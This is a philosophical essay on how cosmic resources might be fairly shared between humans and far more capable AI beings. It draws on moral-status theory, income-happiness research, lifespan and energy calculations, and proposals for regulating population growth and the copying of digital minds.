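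These problems are serious if AI beings govern humans, but less so if they leave humans to govern themselves. San Marino is a country of about 34,000 people surrounded by Italy, which could occupy it in a day. Its citizens make their own laws, and hardly anyone would call them Italy's slaves. They don't need to understand everything Italian officials do, only to notice if Italy starts interfering with them. Humans might find interference by AI beings harder to notice, since AI beings could influence an election without leaving any trace.

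A more basic doubt is whether humans could be the equals of beings a million times more capable. Among humans, equal standing does not require equal ability. A brilliant mathematician and a neighbour who struggles with arithmetic each have one vote, and killing either would be equally wrong. Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) offers an explanation of this equality that could extend to AI beings.

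Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being is a person if it can reason about what to do, or can hold others accountable and be held accountable itself. All persons have the same moral status, however well they do these things. A person whose reasoning improved enormously would be an enhanced person with that same status. If AI beings are persons in this sense, humans are their moral equals, even if humans think much more slowly.

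Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, objects that human equality doesn't rule out a higher threshold of moral status. A language school might put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and more fluent students in an advanced one. Perhaps all human persons are in the intermediate class, and much more capable beings would have a higher status.

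Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person, because nobody has explained what would give it that status. Agar replies that humans may be unable to understand the explanation, because the status might depend on a kind of reasoning they can't do. He suggests deferring to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to better mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1.

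But mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1, whereas AI beings could gain Earth if they outranked humans. The AI beings might be sincere and still be biased, as people may have been when they concluded that they ranked above every other animal. Humans therefore have good reason to want evidence beyond the AI beings' own claim, even though Agar is right that failing to imagine a higher status doesn't prove that there isn't one.

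Suppose AI beings really did have a higher status than humans. Agar discusses Jeff McMahan's suggestion that it might be harder to justify sacrificing such beings than sacrificing humans. For example, even if it were permissible to kill one innocent human to save a million others, it might be wrong to kill one AI being to save the same million. Humans could then lose some conflicts that they would have won as equals. It might also be harder for them to complain about their lower rank, since the AI beings really would matter more.

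Even if humans had lower moral status than AI beings, they could still object to domination, because Pettit's complaint is about power and a being of lower status can be at another's mercy. AI beings might also be owed more resources without having higher status. A patient with a broken leg gets more of a doctor's time than one with a cough, but not because the first patient matters more. Similarly, super-beneficiaries who had much more to gain from a star could have a stronger claim to it.

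Anderson's theory has particular trouble with people who can't take part in society as equals. Course notes from Pomona College raise this problem for people who are terminally ill or have mental disabilities, and suggest that there may be humanitarian reasons, unrelated to equality, to care for them. If no amount of help would let humans take part as equals in a society run by AI beings, they would have to rely on a claim based on need or live in a society of their own. There they could treat one another as equals, though they might still rank below the AI beings outside it.

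### Standing as part of having enough

Sufficientarians can accept much of this by counting standing as one of the things people need enough of. Nussbaum's list of capabilities already includes taking part in political decisions. Anderson's own view about resources is close to sufficientarianism, since she wants everyone to have enough to function as an equal citizen. If standing counts, the people with two million galaxies don't have enough, because a council they can't control may overrule any of their laws.

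This answer doesn't require everyone to be equally rich. Giving humans control over their own laws could improve their standing without transferring any resources.

But sufficientarians who answer this way have to accept that health, homes and schools alone don't show whether humans have enough. Two groups could live in the same comfort, yet one could have too little because a more powerful neighbour could take it all away. This weakens the claim that inequality above the threshold doesn't matter. Sharp notes that Kolodny wants substantial limits on inequality of wealth because rich people can turn wealth into political influence. If AI beings can do the same, humans could need more resources for secure standing as AI beings get richer, even if humans need no more for food and medicine.

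It also becomes less certain that AI beings can give humans enough while giving up almost nothing. Sparing Earth would take little from them, but limiting their own power might require them to give up the ability to stop humans from building a dangerous rival. If standing is part of the threshold and Crisp is right that people below it have absolute priority, AI beings who already live well would have to accept that risk before doing anything more for themselves, unless doing so threatened to push somebody else below the threshold.

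## Whether people stop benefiting from more resources

How much humans would lose by accepting a small share depends on whether, and how soon, they would stop benefiting from a larger one. People who disagree about this often have different benefits in mind. Suppose AI beings offer a galaxy to a woman on Earth. She may be no happier day to day, because she already has a home and friends she likes. But the galaxy's energy might let her live much longer, and it would have room for trillions of people she'll never meet. A biological person's well-being, the length of her life, and the value of the whole human future should therefore be considered separately, since more resources could add almost nothing to one while still greatly increasing another.

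### Income and happiness

Most of the evidence about well-being comes from surveys of income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey of Americans and found that day-to-day happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Well-being rose with the logarithm of income, almost exactly as steeply above $80,000 as below it, so going from $20,000 to $60,000 came with the same improvement as going from $60,000 to $180,000. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions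 about the previous day, and most people on low incomes already gave the happiest possible answers, which left little room for richer people to score higher.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off above an income of $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, and they suggest that money may do little for miseries such as bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

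Even this compromise is disputed. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the reanalysis took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he let the data determine the curve, he found no strong evidence that unhappy people stop benefiting from higher income, and he had little data above $200,000. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, argues that well-being does plateau at around $200,000.

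Income has a small effect on happiness, whatever the exact shape of the relationship. The correlation between income and momentary happiness was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation between people. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third as large an effect on happiness as a headache did.

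Surveys provide much less data on the very rich. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that several large surveys put everyone above $120,000 or $150,000 into one group, which in one case was only 0.67 percent of the sample. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples, of 2,129 and 49 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, one wealthy sample was of millionaires from around the world and the other came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy rated theirs close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

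That large difference doesn't mean that the curve gets steeper. On a logarithmic curve, if going from $15,000 to $75,000 adds one unit of satisfaction, adding three more units takes a further 125-fold increase, to about $9.4 million a year. Many of the wealthy could have incomes that high. The difference also doesn't show that every further million helps. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* describes a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries, among whom greater wealth predicted hardly any extra happiness.

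These studies also compare different people at one time, so they can't show how far money causes happiness, because cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) came closer to isolating the cause by studying Swedish lottery winners. Large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, but had a smaller effect on how happy they said they felt.

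In the phone data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness, which may be the most useful finding for humans living beside AI beings. If money helps mainly by giving people control, humans who owned two million galaxies under a council that could overrule them might benefit much less than their wealth suggests. They might benefit more from owning fewer galaxies without such a council.

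### Why the surveys don't reach cosmic resources

Killingsworth left out households with incomes below $10,000 and put the 1.2 percent with incomes above $500,000 into a single group, so his data cover less than two tenfold increases in income. Going from $10,000 a year to $1 billion would take only five. If ten billion people shared 0.01 percent of the reachable universe's starlight, each would have about 10^29 times the energy an average person uses now, which is 29 tenfold increases. Sharing all of the starlight would add four more.

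Suppose the curve continued anyway. It rises five points between $15,000 and $250,000, or about four points for every tenfold increase, so people with all cosmic resources would be about 16 points happier than people with 0.01 percent of them. But at that rate, the 33 tenfold increases between today's energy use and all the starlight in the reachable universe would add more than 130 points to a 100-point scale. Either the curve flattens long before then, or people would have experiences too good for today's scale to measure.

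Income is also an imperfect stand-in for energy. It buys other people's work and a higher rank in society, which a distant galaxy doesn't provide. Today's rich also can't buy a cure for ageing or a better memory, but people with advanced technology might be able to. More surveys of billionaires wouldn't settle how people with that technology would feel. The best evidence would come from randomly giving some people far more resources and technology than others, and measuring their well-being for decades on a scale without a fixed top. Even that experiment wouldn't show the effect of resources beyond those it handed out.

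### Lifespans

The critic of *AI 2040* who wants to stop people from selling their shares accepts that luxury has steeply diminishing returns, so a second mansion adds little to the first. But the critic argues that inequality in space is mainly inequality in lifespan, because how long a person can live is nearly proportional to the energy she has stored. Someone with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

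Suppose a woman who doesn't age lives on 500 watts, roughly what a decent life takes, not counting the light needed to grow her food. She uses 1.6 × 10^10 joules a year. If she gets her energy by dropping matter into a black hole and collecting 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, one kilogram keeps her alive for about 325,000 years, and two kilograms for twice as long. Adding 10,000 watts of light for crops would make both periods 21 times shorter, but two kilograms would still last twice as long as one.

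The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident kills her.

| Matter she owns | Years it lasts | Years she can expect to live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 325,000 | 277,000 |
| 10 kilograms | 3.2 million | 961,000 |
| 100 kilograms | 32 million | 1 million |
| Her part of 0.01 percent of the Sun's mass | 6.5 × 10^21 | 1 million |
| Her part of the Sun's whole mass | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1 million |

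The last two rows divide the matter equally among ten billion people. If accidents can't kill her, she loses 99.99 percent of the years she could have had by accepting 0.01 percent of the Sun's mass. She would still live for about 470 billion times the present age of the universe, but the critic is right that the loss is proportional. If accidents can kill her, 100 kilograms is nearly as good as a star, because she will almost certainly die before she uses it up.

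The critic could reply that more resources also make people safer. Someone might use them for better shielding, or to keep a recording of her brain in another star system. If she could use everything she owned to make accidents rarer, she might keep benefiting from more resources. Whether she would is an engineering question, except that the recording helps only if the person it restores would really be her.

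The value of a life might also not grow in proportion to its length. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and has lost interest in everything. He argues that someone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things worth doing, and that someone who changed enough to avoid this might have no reason to care about the person she would become. Many people would still choose the extra years and see how they turned out. Nobody has experienced a ten-billionth year of life, so deciding whether it would be worth as much as the fiftieth would take an argument about what makes a life good.

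The lifespan argument also works only for stored energy. If the woman gets a steady flow of sunlight instead, 1,000 watts won't make her live twice as long as 500 unless she saves the surplus.

### Faster minds

A person who became software could use more resources each year by thinking faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that at low speeds, doubling the spending on a digital mind's hardware would buy nearly twice as many years of experience in each calendar year. Further increases would cost more as the mind approached the limits of technology. They add that existing people can receive these gains, which matters to anyone who thinks we have duties to existing people but no duty to create new ones.

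If an uploaded woman needs 500 watts to think at human speed, and the power she needs rises in proportion to her speed, an equal share of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 17 megawatts, would let her think 34,000 times as fast. In the million calendar years before an accident was likely to kill her, she could have 34 billion years of experience. But if she had a fixed stock of energy, thinking faster would only use it up sooner.

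The benefit of resources is therefore nearly linear over a far wider range for digital people than for biological people, but 0.01 percent may still be enough. A digital person running at a million times human speed, which Shulman and Bostrom think may be possible, would need about half a gigawatt. If ten billion people shared 0.01 percent of the Sun's output, each would have 7,600 times that much power.

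She might have other uses for the rest, such as a bigger mind or copies of herself. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether, as a mind gets larger, its well-being grows faster or slower than the resources needed to build it. Tests on actual digital minds might show how many resources speed and size require, but they couldn't show whether a thousand copies living for a year each give one woman a thousand more years.

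### The value of the whole human future

Even if no individual had any use for another galaxy, a larger share of cosmic resources could support more people. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether the value of the future keeps rising with its resources. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is equally as good as a 50% chance of that best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

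Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, on Earth or beyond, and nature flourishes. On a linear view, where each further star's worth of good lives adds as much value as the last, this future wastes almost all the value that was possible. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of it. On a bounded view, the value of the future has an upper limit, and a common-sense utopia might already be most of the way there. In one illustration, they give it a value of 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded views. The linear figure is too high, since a utopia confined to the solar system would use far less than a galaxy.

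On the linear view, 0.01 percent of the reachable universe is worth 0.01 percent as much as all of it, so humanity should give up that share for a 1-in-5,000 chance of getting everything, even though it would then almost certainly die out. This is hard to accept, and few of the ten billion people on Earth would take the bet.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that bounded views have serious problems too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be tiny beside those of countless alien civilisations. The view would then be linear in practice, because a small enough piece of a curve is almost straight. If the limit instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, people might have to choose an option that gives the universe as a whole worse prospects.

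Bounded views also need a way to combine good and bad. Suppose a view sets separate, equal limits on how much good and bad can each count, and one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the good limit. Then one solar system of miserable people, anywhere among 20 billion galaxies, gets more than halfway to the bad limit. The future would have less than half its possible value, however well everyone else lived. On this view, a small share that people could keep free of misery might be better than a large share that they couldn't.

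The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Then a million galaxies of happiness could cancel out a million galaxies of misery, and adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, and conclude that on most plausible views a future must meet very demanding conditions to achieve most of its possible value.

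A small fraction of the possible value can still be a lot of value. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. The people in it could be as happy as anyone has ever been.

Settling whether value is linear would take an argument about whether a happy life adds less to the world when there are already many others, and about which gambles with humanity's survival are reasonable. Happiness surveys can't answer those questions. Astronomy could help a little, because a bounded view that covers the whole universe is nearly linear only if the universe contains a great deal of value besides ours.

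Even if the linear view is correct, it doesn't establish that humans should have the galaxies. When Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the Milky Way with everything else, they assume that the other galaxies wouldn't otherwise go to extremely good uses. Supporting flourishing digital minds could be such a use. Anyone arguing from the linear view to a large human share would also have to show that AI beings would waste the galaxies, or that human lives add something to the universe that digital lives can't.

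## Whether the share must grow when the population grows

Even people who want nothing more for themselves may want children, who will need resources too. Suppose AI beings guarantee ten billion people enough to live on, and the population then grows by 1 percent a year. After a thousand years there would be about two hundred trillion people. Unless growth stopped long before then, the AI beings would have to provide 20,000 times as much as they first promised, or each person would get a 20,000th of what her ancestors had.

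### How quickly growth uses up a share

At 500 watts each, roughly what a decent life takes apart from the light that grows food, ten billion people use 5 × 10^12 watts. If their number grows by 1 percent a year, it doubles about every 70 years. A share of E watts then lasts for

ln(E ÷ (5 × 10^12)) ÷ ln(1.01) years

before there is less than 500 watts for each person.

| Humanity's share | Power | People it supports at 500 watts | Years it lasts |
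|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1,050 |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 7.6 × 10^23 | 3,200 |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 4 × 10^37 W | 8 × 10^34 | 5,800 |
| 0.01 percent of the reachable universe's starlight | 4 × 10^42 W | 8 × 10^39 | 6,900 |
| All of the reachable universe's starlight | 4 × 10^46 W | 8 × 10^43 | 7,800 |

Owning the whole reachable universe instead of a ten-thousandth of it would give people only about 900 more years of growth. Slower growth would delay the shortage but not prevent it. Even at 0.1 percent a year, people would need all the starlight in the reachable universe after 78,000 years, a very short time compared with the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable.

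People also couldn't reach new stars fast enough to keep up with population growth. If they spread out in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of the time since they left, so after t years its annual growth rate is 3/t. That rate is 3 percent after a century, well above the population's, but it falls to 1 percent after 300 years, and from then on the population grows faster than the volume. Even if every star were as bright as the Sun, and stars were as common everywhere as they are within 1,000 light-years of Earth, there would be less than 500 watts per person after about 5,300 years. That is only about 2,100 years later than if people had stayed near the Sun. Real travellers would gain less time, because they would be slower and most stars are dimmer.

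Even giving humanity everything would not satisfy a claim to a share that keeps pace with steady exponential growth. If humanity has a claim to more resources as it grows, that claim must have a limit.

Long lives would increase the demand for resources much less than exponential growth would. Our World in Data, a statistics website, counts 132 million births and 63 million deaths in 2025. If nobody died and births stayed at roughly 130 million a year, the population would grow by 130 billion in a millennium. The planet would be very crowded by today's standards, but it would take about 2.6 million years for the population to grow so large that Earth's sunlight provided only 500 watts per person. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output could provide at least that much per person for hundreds of billions of years of such growth, if the Sun lasted that long.

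Whether births stay constant depends on family size. If nobody dies and women have two children each, every generation is about as large as the one before, and the total population rises in a straight line. If they have three, each generation is 50% larger than the last, and the population grows exponentially. If they average 1.75, each generation is an eighth smaller than the last, and a generation and all its descendants never number more than eight times that generation's original size. People who lived forever could therefore keep having children within a finite share, with no law limiting births, as long as they chose to have small enough families.

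Many people already choose small families. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rate of about 2.1 would keep the population constant at present death rates. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier.

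Population projections beyond 2100 vary widely. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, women have 1.75 children on average in the long run, and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

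Basing a permanent division of the universe on these projections would be risky. They describe people who age, work for a living and find children expensive, and advanced AI could change all of that. A small community could also reverse a population decline. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every 25 years and kept its children as members, the group would grow from 10 million to about 10 billion in 250 years, even if everyone else had stopped having children. The Amish population in North America has doubled about every 20 years for several decades.

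A constant population could exhaust its share just as quickly if each person used 1 percent more energy every year. So a rule that covers only the number of people can't guarantee that a share will last.

### The one-eighth rule

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose limiting total use instead. They argue that, as long as economic growth is exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. Those materials include planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun. They might also exclude Jupiter, because lifting anything out of its gravity could take too much energy.

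They chose one-eighth because use can then double only three more times, to a quarter, a half, and finally everything. At 3.5 percent growth a year, roughly the rate at which iron production has grown since the Industrial Revolution, use doubles every 20 years. People who noticed the problem at one-eighth would have 60 years to build an economy that needed no new materials.

That limit, one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt, is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore. But a millionfold increase takes only 20 doublings, so Elvis and Milligan calculate that a space economy growing by 3.5 percent a year would reach the limit in about 400 years. The icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, might contain ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, which would add about 60 years. The more distant Oort cloud of comets would add another 80.

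Elvis and Milligan think people are bad at judging this kind of growth until it is nearly over. They give the example of two dozen rabbits released in Australia in 1859, which had become 22 million within six years. About eleven months before they reached that number, there would have been fewer than 3 million, and a farmer might have thought there was still plenty of time.

An earlier warning would allow more time but be less reliable. A century of growth at 3 percent multiplies an economy by 19, and at 3.5 percent by 31. Someone who gives a warning five or six doublings ahead could easily be wrong about the date, and people might stop listening. Elvis and Milligan still want people to adopt the rule long before they need it, because it will be much harder to introduce once companies have plans for the remaining seven-eighths.

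*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes other proposals for wilderness in space, under which people owe duties to planets and moons. Their supporters want to leave these worlds as untouched as possible, and point to the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that this can work. Elvis and Milligan mainly want to keep later generations from running out of resources, so they would let people set the rule aside if growth stopped being exponential and couldn't start again, or if people found a reliable way to stop it whenever they liked.

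People on a reserve could apply the same rule to their own share. If they had Earth's sunlight and grew by 1 percent a year, they would be using one-eighth of it after about 840 years and all of it 210 years later. They would see little sign of trouble before the one-eighth point. After 500 years, with nearly half their time gone, they would be using only 0.4 percent of the sunlight.

The rule gives almost no protection against minds that can copy themselves quickly. A digital population that doubled every day would go from using one-eighth of its share to using all of it in three days. A 60-year warning would have to come about 22,000 doublings before the share was used up, but fewer than 150 doublings separate a single mind from a population that would use all the starlight in the reachable universe at 500 watts per mind. A limit on fast copying therefore has to be in place before the copying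 starts.

### Who should provide for a new person

Suppose ten people each own one of an island's ten fields, and one couple has eight children. If the islanders divide the fields equally again, each person gets a little over half a field, and the other eight adults lose almost half of what they owned. If the couple has to provide for its own children, the other adults keep their fields, and the family of ten has to live on two.

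In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argues that every child is entitled to a fair share of resources, but that the parents should provide it because they are responsible for the child's existence. "Babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control," he writes. He sees no reason why two people should be able to reduce everyone else's fair share by choosing to have a baby.

AI beings had even less to do with human births than the neighbours did. If Rakowski is right, they don't have to enlarge humanity's share whenever people have larger families. By the same reasoning, if an AI being decides to make a million copies of itself, people shouldn't have to give up resources to support them, because they had no part in that decision.

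The difficulty is that the eight children didn't choose to be born. They can reasonably complain that their parents left them with too little, but they would still be hungry. If their neighbours have far more than they need, letting the children starve to teach their parents a lesson would be cruel. For the same reason, AI beings with a galaxy to spare would probably owe hungry human children food, though they might fairly recover it from the parents' share later.

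Paula Casal and Andrew Williams examine how having children affects other people's shares in "Rights, Equality and Procreation" (1995). They argue that, if everybody should have equal resources, justice may require taxing parents whose children leave others worse off without requiring anyone to subsidise parents whose children make others better off. This difference makes sense if people don't usually have to pay for benefits they never asked for. For example, a man who plants roses in front of his house can't bill his neighbours for them, but his neighbours can ask for compensation if he diverts their stream to water the roses.

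Serena Olsaretti thinks people without children may owe parents something. In "Children as Public Goods?" (2013), she points out that public pensions and similar institutions spread the benefits of other people's children across the whole society. Today's children will pay for the old age of childless people, but parents bear most of the cost of raising those children. She argues that it can be unfair to take part in such an arrangement without sharing its costs.

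This argument doesn't easily extend to AI beings, because they don't rely on human taxpayers to support them in old age. It might not even apply among humans if machines did nearly all the work. But children could still benefit others by keeping humanity going. A childless woman who wants humanity to last relies on others to raise the next generation, so it might be fair to ask her to contribute. That would justify sharing the cost of enough births to sustain the population, but not to double it.

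Hillel Steiner's theory gives newcomers a much stronger claim than Rakowski's does, because it extends the equal claim to natural resources to each new person who can hold rights. Her claim is against everyone who has taken such resources. It doesn't depend on whether her parents were rich or careful, which is a great advantage for a child born into a poor family.

A per-head share would also give humans a strong incentive to multiply. If ten billion humans and a hundred trillion digital minds divide resources equally per head, digital minds provide 99.99 percent of each new human's share. Doubling the human population would double humanity's share and reduce each existing human's resources by only 0.01 percent. Digital minds could respond by doubling their own number, which would cut each individual's resources nearly in half. Even if neither side wanted more people for their own sake, each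 could end up creating billions of them to keep the other from gaining a larger share.

A rule announced in advance could prevent this without taking anything from people who already exist. Someone who will be born in 3000 doesn't yet have needs that anybody is failing to meet. If AI beings told humans today that the reserve wouldn't grow, people could plan their families accordingly. AI beings who waited until the population had doubled would have to refuse help to children who already existed.

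### Singer's projected populations

Peter Singer faced a similar problem in *One World* (2002) when he discussed how countries should divide the right to emit greenhouse gases. He favours equal shares per person. But if a country's allowance rises with its population, other countries have to emit less when that country grows. Singer suggests avoiding this by tying each country's allowance to a fixed population figure.

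Basing allowances on current population would be hard on countries with many young people, because their populations will rise for decades even if families are small. Singer therefore suggests using UN estimates of each country's population at some future date. A country that grew more slowly than expected would then have a larger allowance per citizen, and one that grew faster would have a smaller one, but other countries' allowances would not change.

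If countries divided a resource by population, the date of the population figures could matter a great deal. The United Nations expects the total population of nine countries, including Niger, Somalia and Angola, to double between 2024 and 2054, while the population of 63 countries and areas had already peaked by 2024. If the division used 2024 populations, people in those nine countries would have half as much each by 2054. Using the projections for 2054 instead would give them more than a full share each until 2054, and a full share then.

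AI beings might set aside enough for humanity's expected peak of 10.3 billion people. Each person would then have about two and a half times the planned amount if the population fell to 4.2 billion, and about two-thirds of it if the population rose to 15 billion. Neither outcome would be a disaster as long as the original share was generous.

Singer's proposal works because a country can't do much to change a UN forecast. Forecasts for digital minds would be much easier to manipulate. A company could announce plans to build 10^18 of them next year, claim resources for them all, and then build only a few. Humans negotiating with AI beings would also be tempted, though less strongly, to insist on the scenario with 15 billion people because it would get them more. The two sides would probably have to negotiate a number instead of relying on demographers' forecasts.

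### Five rules for one reserve

Suppose AI beings set aside 10 billion megawatts for 10 billion people, or one megawatt each. Half live in a country called Northland, where people have large families, and half in Southland, where the population stays constant. If Northland grows by 1 percent a year, its population will double twice in about 140 years, reaching 20 billion, while Southland will still have 5 billion.

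The table compares five rules. Under a fixed total, everyone alive divides the original reserve equally. Under the frozen head count, each country keeps the amount its original population entitled it to. Under replacement births only, nobody may have a child unless someone has died.

| Rule | People in Northland | Each Northlander gets | Each Southlander gets | AI beings provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
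| Fixed total | 20 billion | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW | 10 billion MW |
| Share per head | 20 billion | 1 MW | 1 MW | 25 billion MW |
| Head count frozen at the start | 20 billion | 0.25 MW | 1 MW | 10 billion MW |
| Replacement births only | 5 billion | 1 MW | 1 MW | 10 billion MW |
| Growth paid for from one's own share | 20 billion | 0.25 MW on average | 1 MW | 10 billion MW |

A fixed total protects AI beings from human population growth but doesn't protect Southland. Each Southlander loses 60 percent of her resources because of decisions made in Northland. Northland's part of the reserve rises from half to 80 percent, so its government might well encourage even larger families.

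A share per head protects both countries but leaves less for AI beings, and it can't last. If both countries grew by 1 percent a year, giving everyone a megawatt would take the Sun's whole output after about 2,450 years. The rule also appeals less to humans if their numbers fall. With 4.2 billion people, the reserve would shrink to 4.2 billion megawatts, while a fixed total would leave each person with about 2.4 megawatts. Humans might like a reserve that grew with the population and never shrank, but they would have trouble explaining to AI beings why that was fair.

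Freezing the head count confines the effects of Northland's growth to Northland. But it treats all Northlanders alike, so even a woman who never had children loses three-quarters of her resources. She would then have good reason to move to Southland, which would have good reason to keep her out.

Allowing only replacement births keeps everybody at one megawatt, but the government has to control who has children. This would be bad even with present lifespans, and worse with much longer ones. If people stopped ageing and had only a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an accident, ten billion people could have only 10,000 babies a year. An average couple would wait half a million years for a child, and people who wanted one sooner might start hoping for others to die in accidents.

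A replacement rule is meant to prevent overcrowding, but it could encourage companies to kill digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a company can delete a digital mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition in its place. They expect economic pressure to make this common, since newer minds would earn more on the same hardware. If the law allowed a company to create a new mind only after an old one had gone, the company would have a further reason to delete the old one.

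The fifth rule requires parents to provide for their children from their own shares, as Rakowski recommends. A Northland couple with two megawatts and four children might leave each child half a megawatt. If each child married someone with the same amount and also had four children, the grandchildren would inherit a quarter of a megawatt each. A couple with two megawatts and two children could leave each child a full megawatt, and a woman with no children would keep her megawatt for life. Nobody would need to move to Southland to protect her share from her neighbours' choices.

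On its own, though, this rule could leave the descendants of large families with almost nothing. The law could prevent that by requiring parents to provide some minimum for each child, say a tenth of a megawatt, which is 200 times the 500 watts in the earlier example. Northland could then have at most 50 billion people, all still living well. But somebody who owned only the minimum could never provide it for a child too, so in time only the rich would have families.

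In 1964, the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested another way to limit births. Every girl approaching adulthood would get licences for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population constant, and people could buy and sell the licences. Some people could then have four children and others none, without the government deciding who. But a poor woman might sell her licences for rent money and regret it later. It would help to ban the sale of the first licence, or to let each woman set aside enough for one child before other people could claim any of her share.

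Drawing on one's own share to support growth, with a guaranteed minimum for each child, seems the fairest of the five rules. AI beings don't have to provide more when humans choose larger families, people in Southland keep what they have, and children don't start life in poverty. But the rule works only if the original share is large enough to divide. If the AI beings gave each person exactly what she needed to live, she would have nothing to give a child until she died. So if the claim to persist includes a reasonable chance to have a family, people who live much longer need a larger share to begin with.

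### Babies made from garden debris

Digital minds might object that all these rules are designed for beings who reproduce slowly. If humans may have as many children as they can support, why shouldn't digital minds make as many copies as they like?

Shulman and Bostrom answer by imagining that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, one person would have about 105,000 babies a year, and about 1,250 people could match today's births worldwide. If even a few people did this without being able to support the babies, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would surely limit how fast people could reproduce.

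They suggest two ways to limit reproduction. Parents could post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating the child, or the government could hand out permits under a quota. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce as quickly as digital minds, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

A bond makes sure that somebody has paid for a child, but unlike a quota, it does little to limit numbers when each child needs few resources. If a digital mind needs only about 4 watts, a 120th of what a human needs, an AI being with one megawatt could provide for about 240,000 copies. None of them would need public support, but they could easily decide an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes duplicates of herself might have to share her voting power with them, much as parents in Northland share their megawatts with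 their children.

A quota limits numbers directly, so it would protect elections as well as welfare systems. But someone must decide how many permits each group gets. If humans received enough permits to have all the children they wanted and digital minds received none, the quota would look like a way to keep humans in power.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a test for prejudice. If two beings function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status. A law that forbade digital minds to reproduce because they ran on silicon would fail this test. But Shulman and Bostrom think that ease of copying may justify different rules for digital minds and otherwise equivalent biological ones, so a law that limited any group that could double its numbers in a day might pass, even if only digital minds were able to.

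On this view, humans can claim reproductive liberty only as long as they reproduce slowly enough for everyone else to adapt. Bostrom and Shulman note that fast digital reproduction would force a society with a universal safety net to regulate births in the short run, whereas ordinary human reproduction would do so only in the very long run. A population that doubles every day would grow a hundred trillion times larger in about 47 days, while a human population growing by 1 percent a year would take about 3,200 years. Anyone who uses this arithmetic to justify restricting digital minds now has to accept that it could later justify restricting their own descendants.

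There may be other reasons to treat human births and the copying of digital minds differently. To limit human births, a government may have to interfere with people's bodies. India sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many under heavy pressure, and officials in China forced women to have abortions under the one-child policy. A government could limit copying by controlling access to computers, which seems much less brutal. Humans might therefore have a stronger claim to be left alone, even if having children matters just as much to digital minds.

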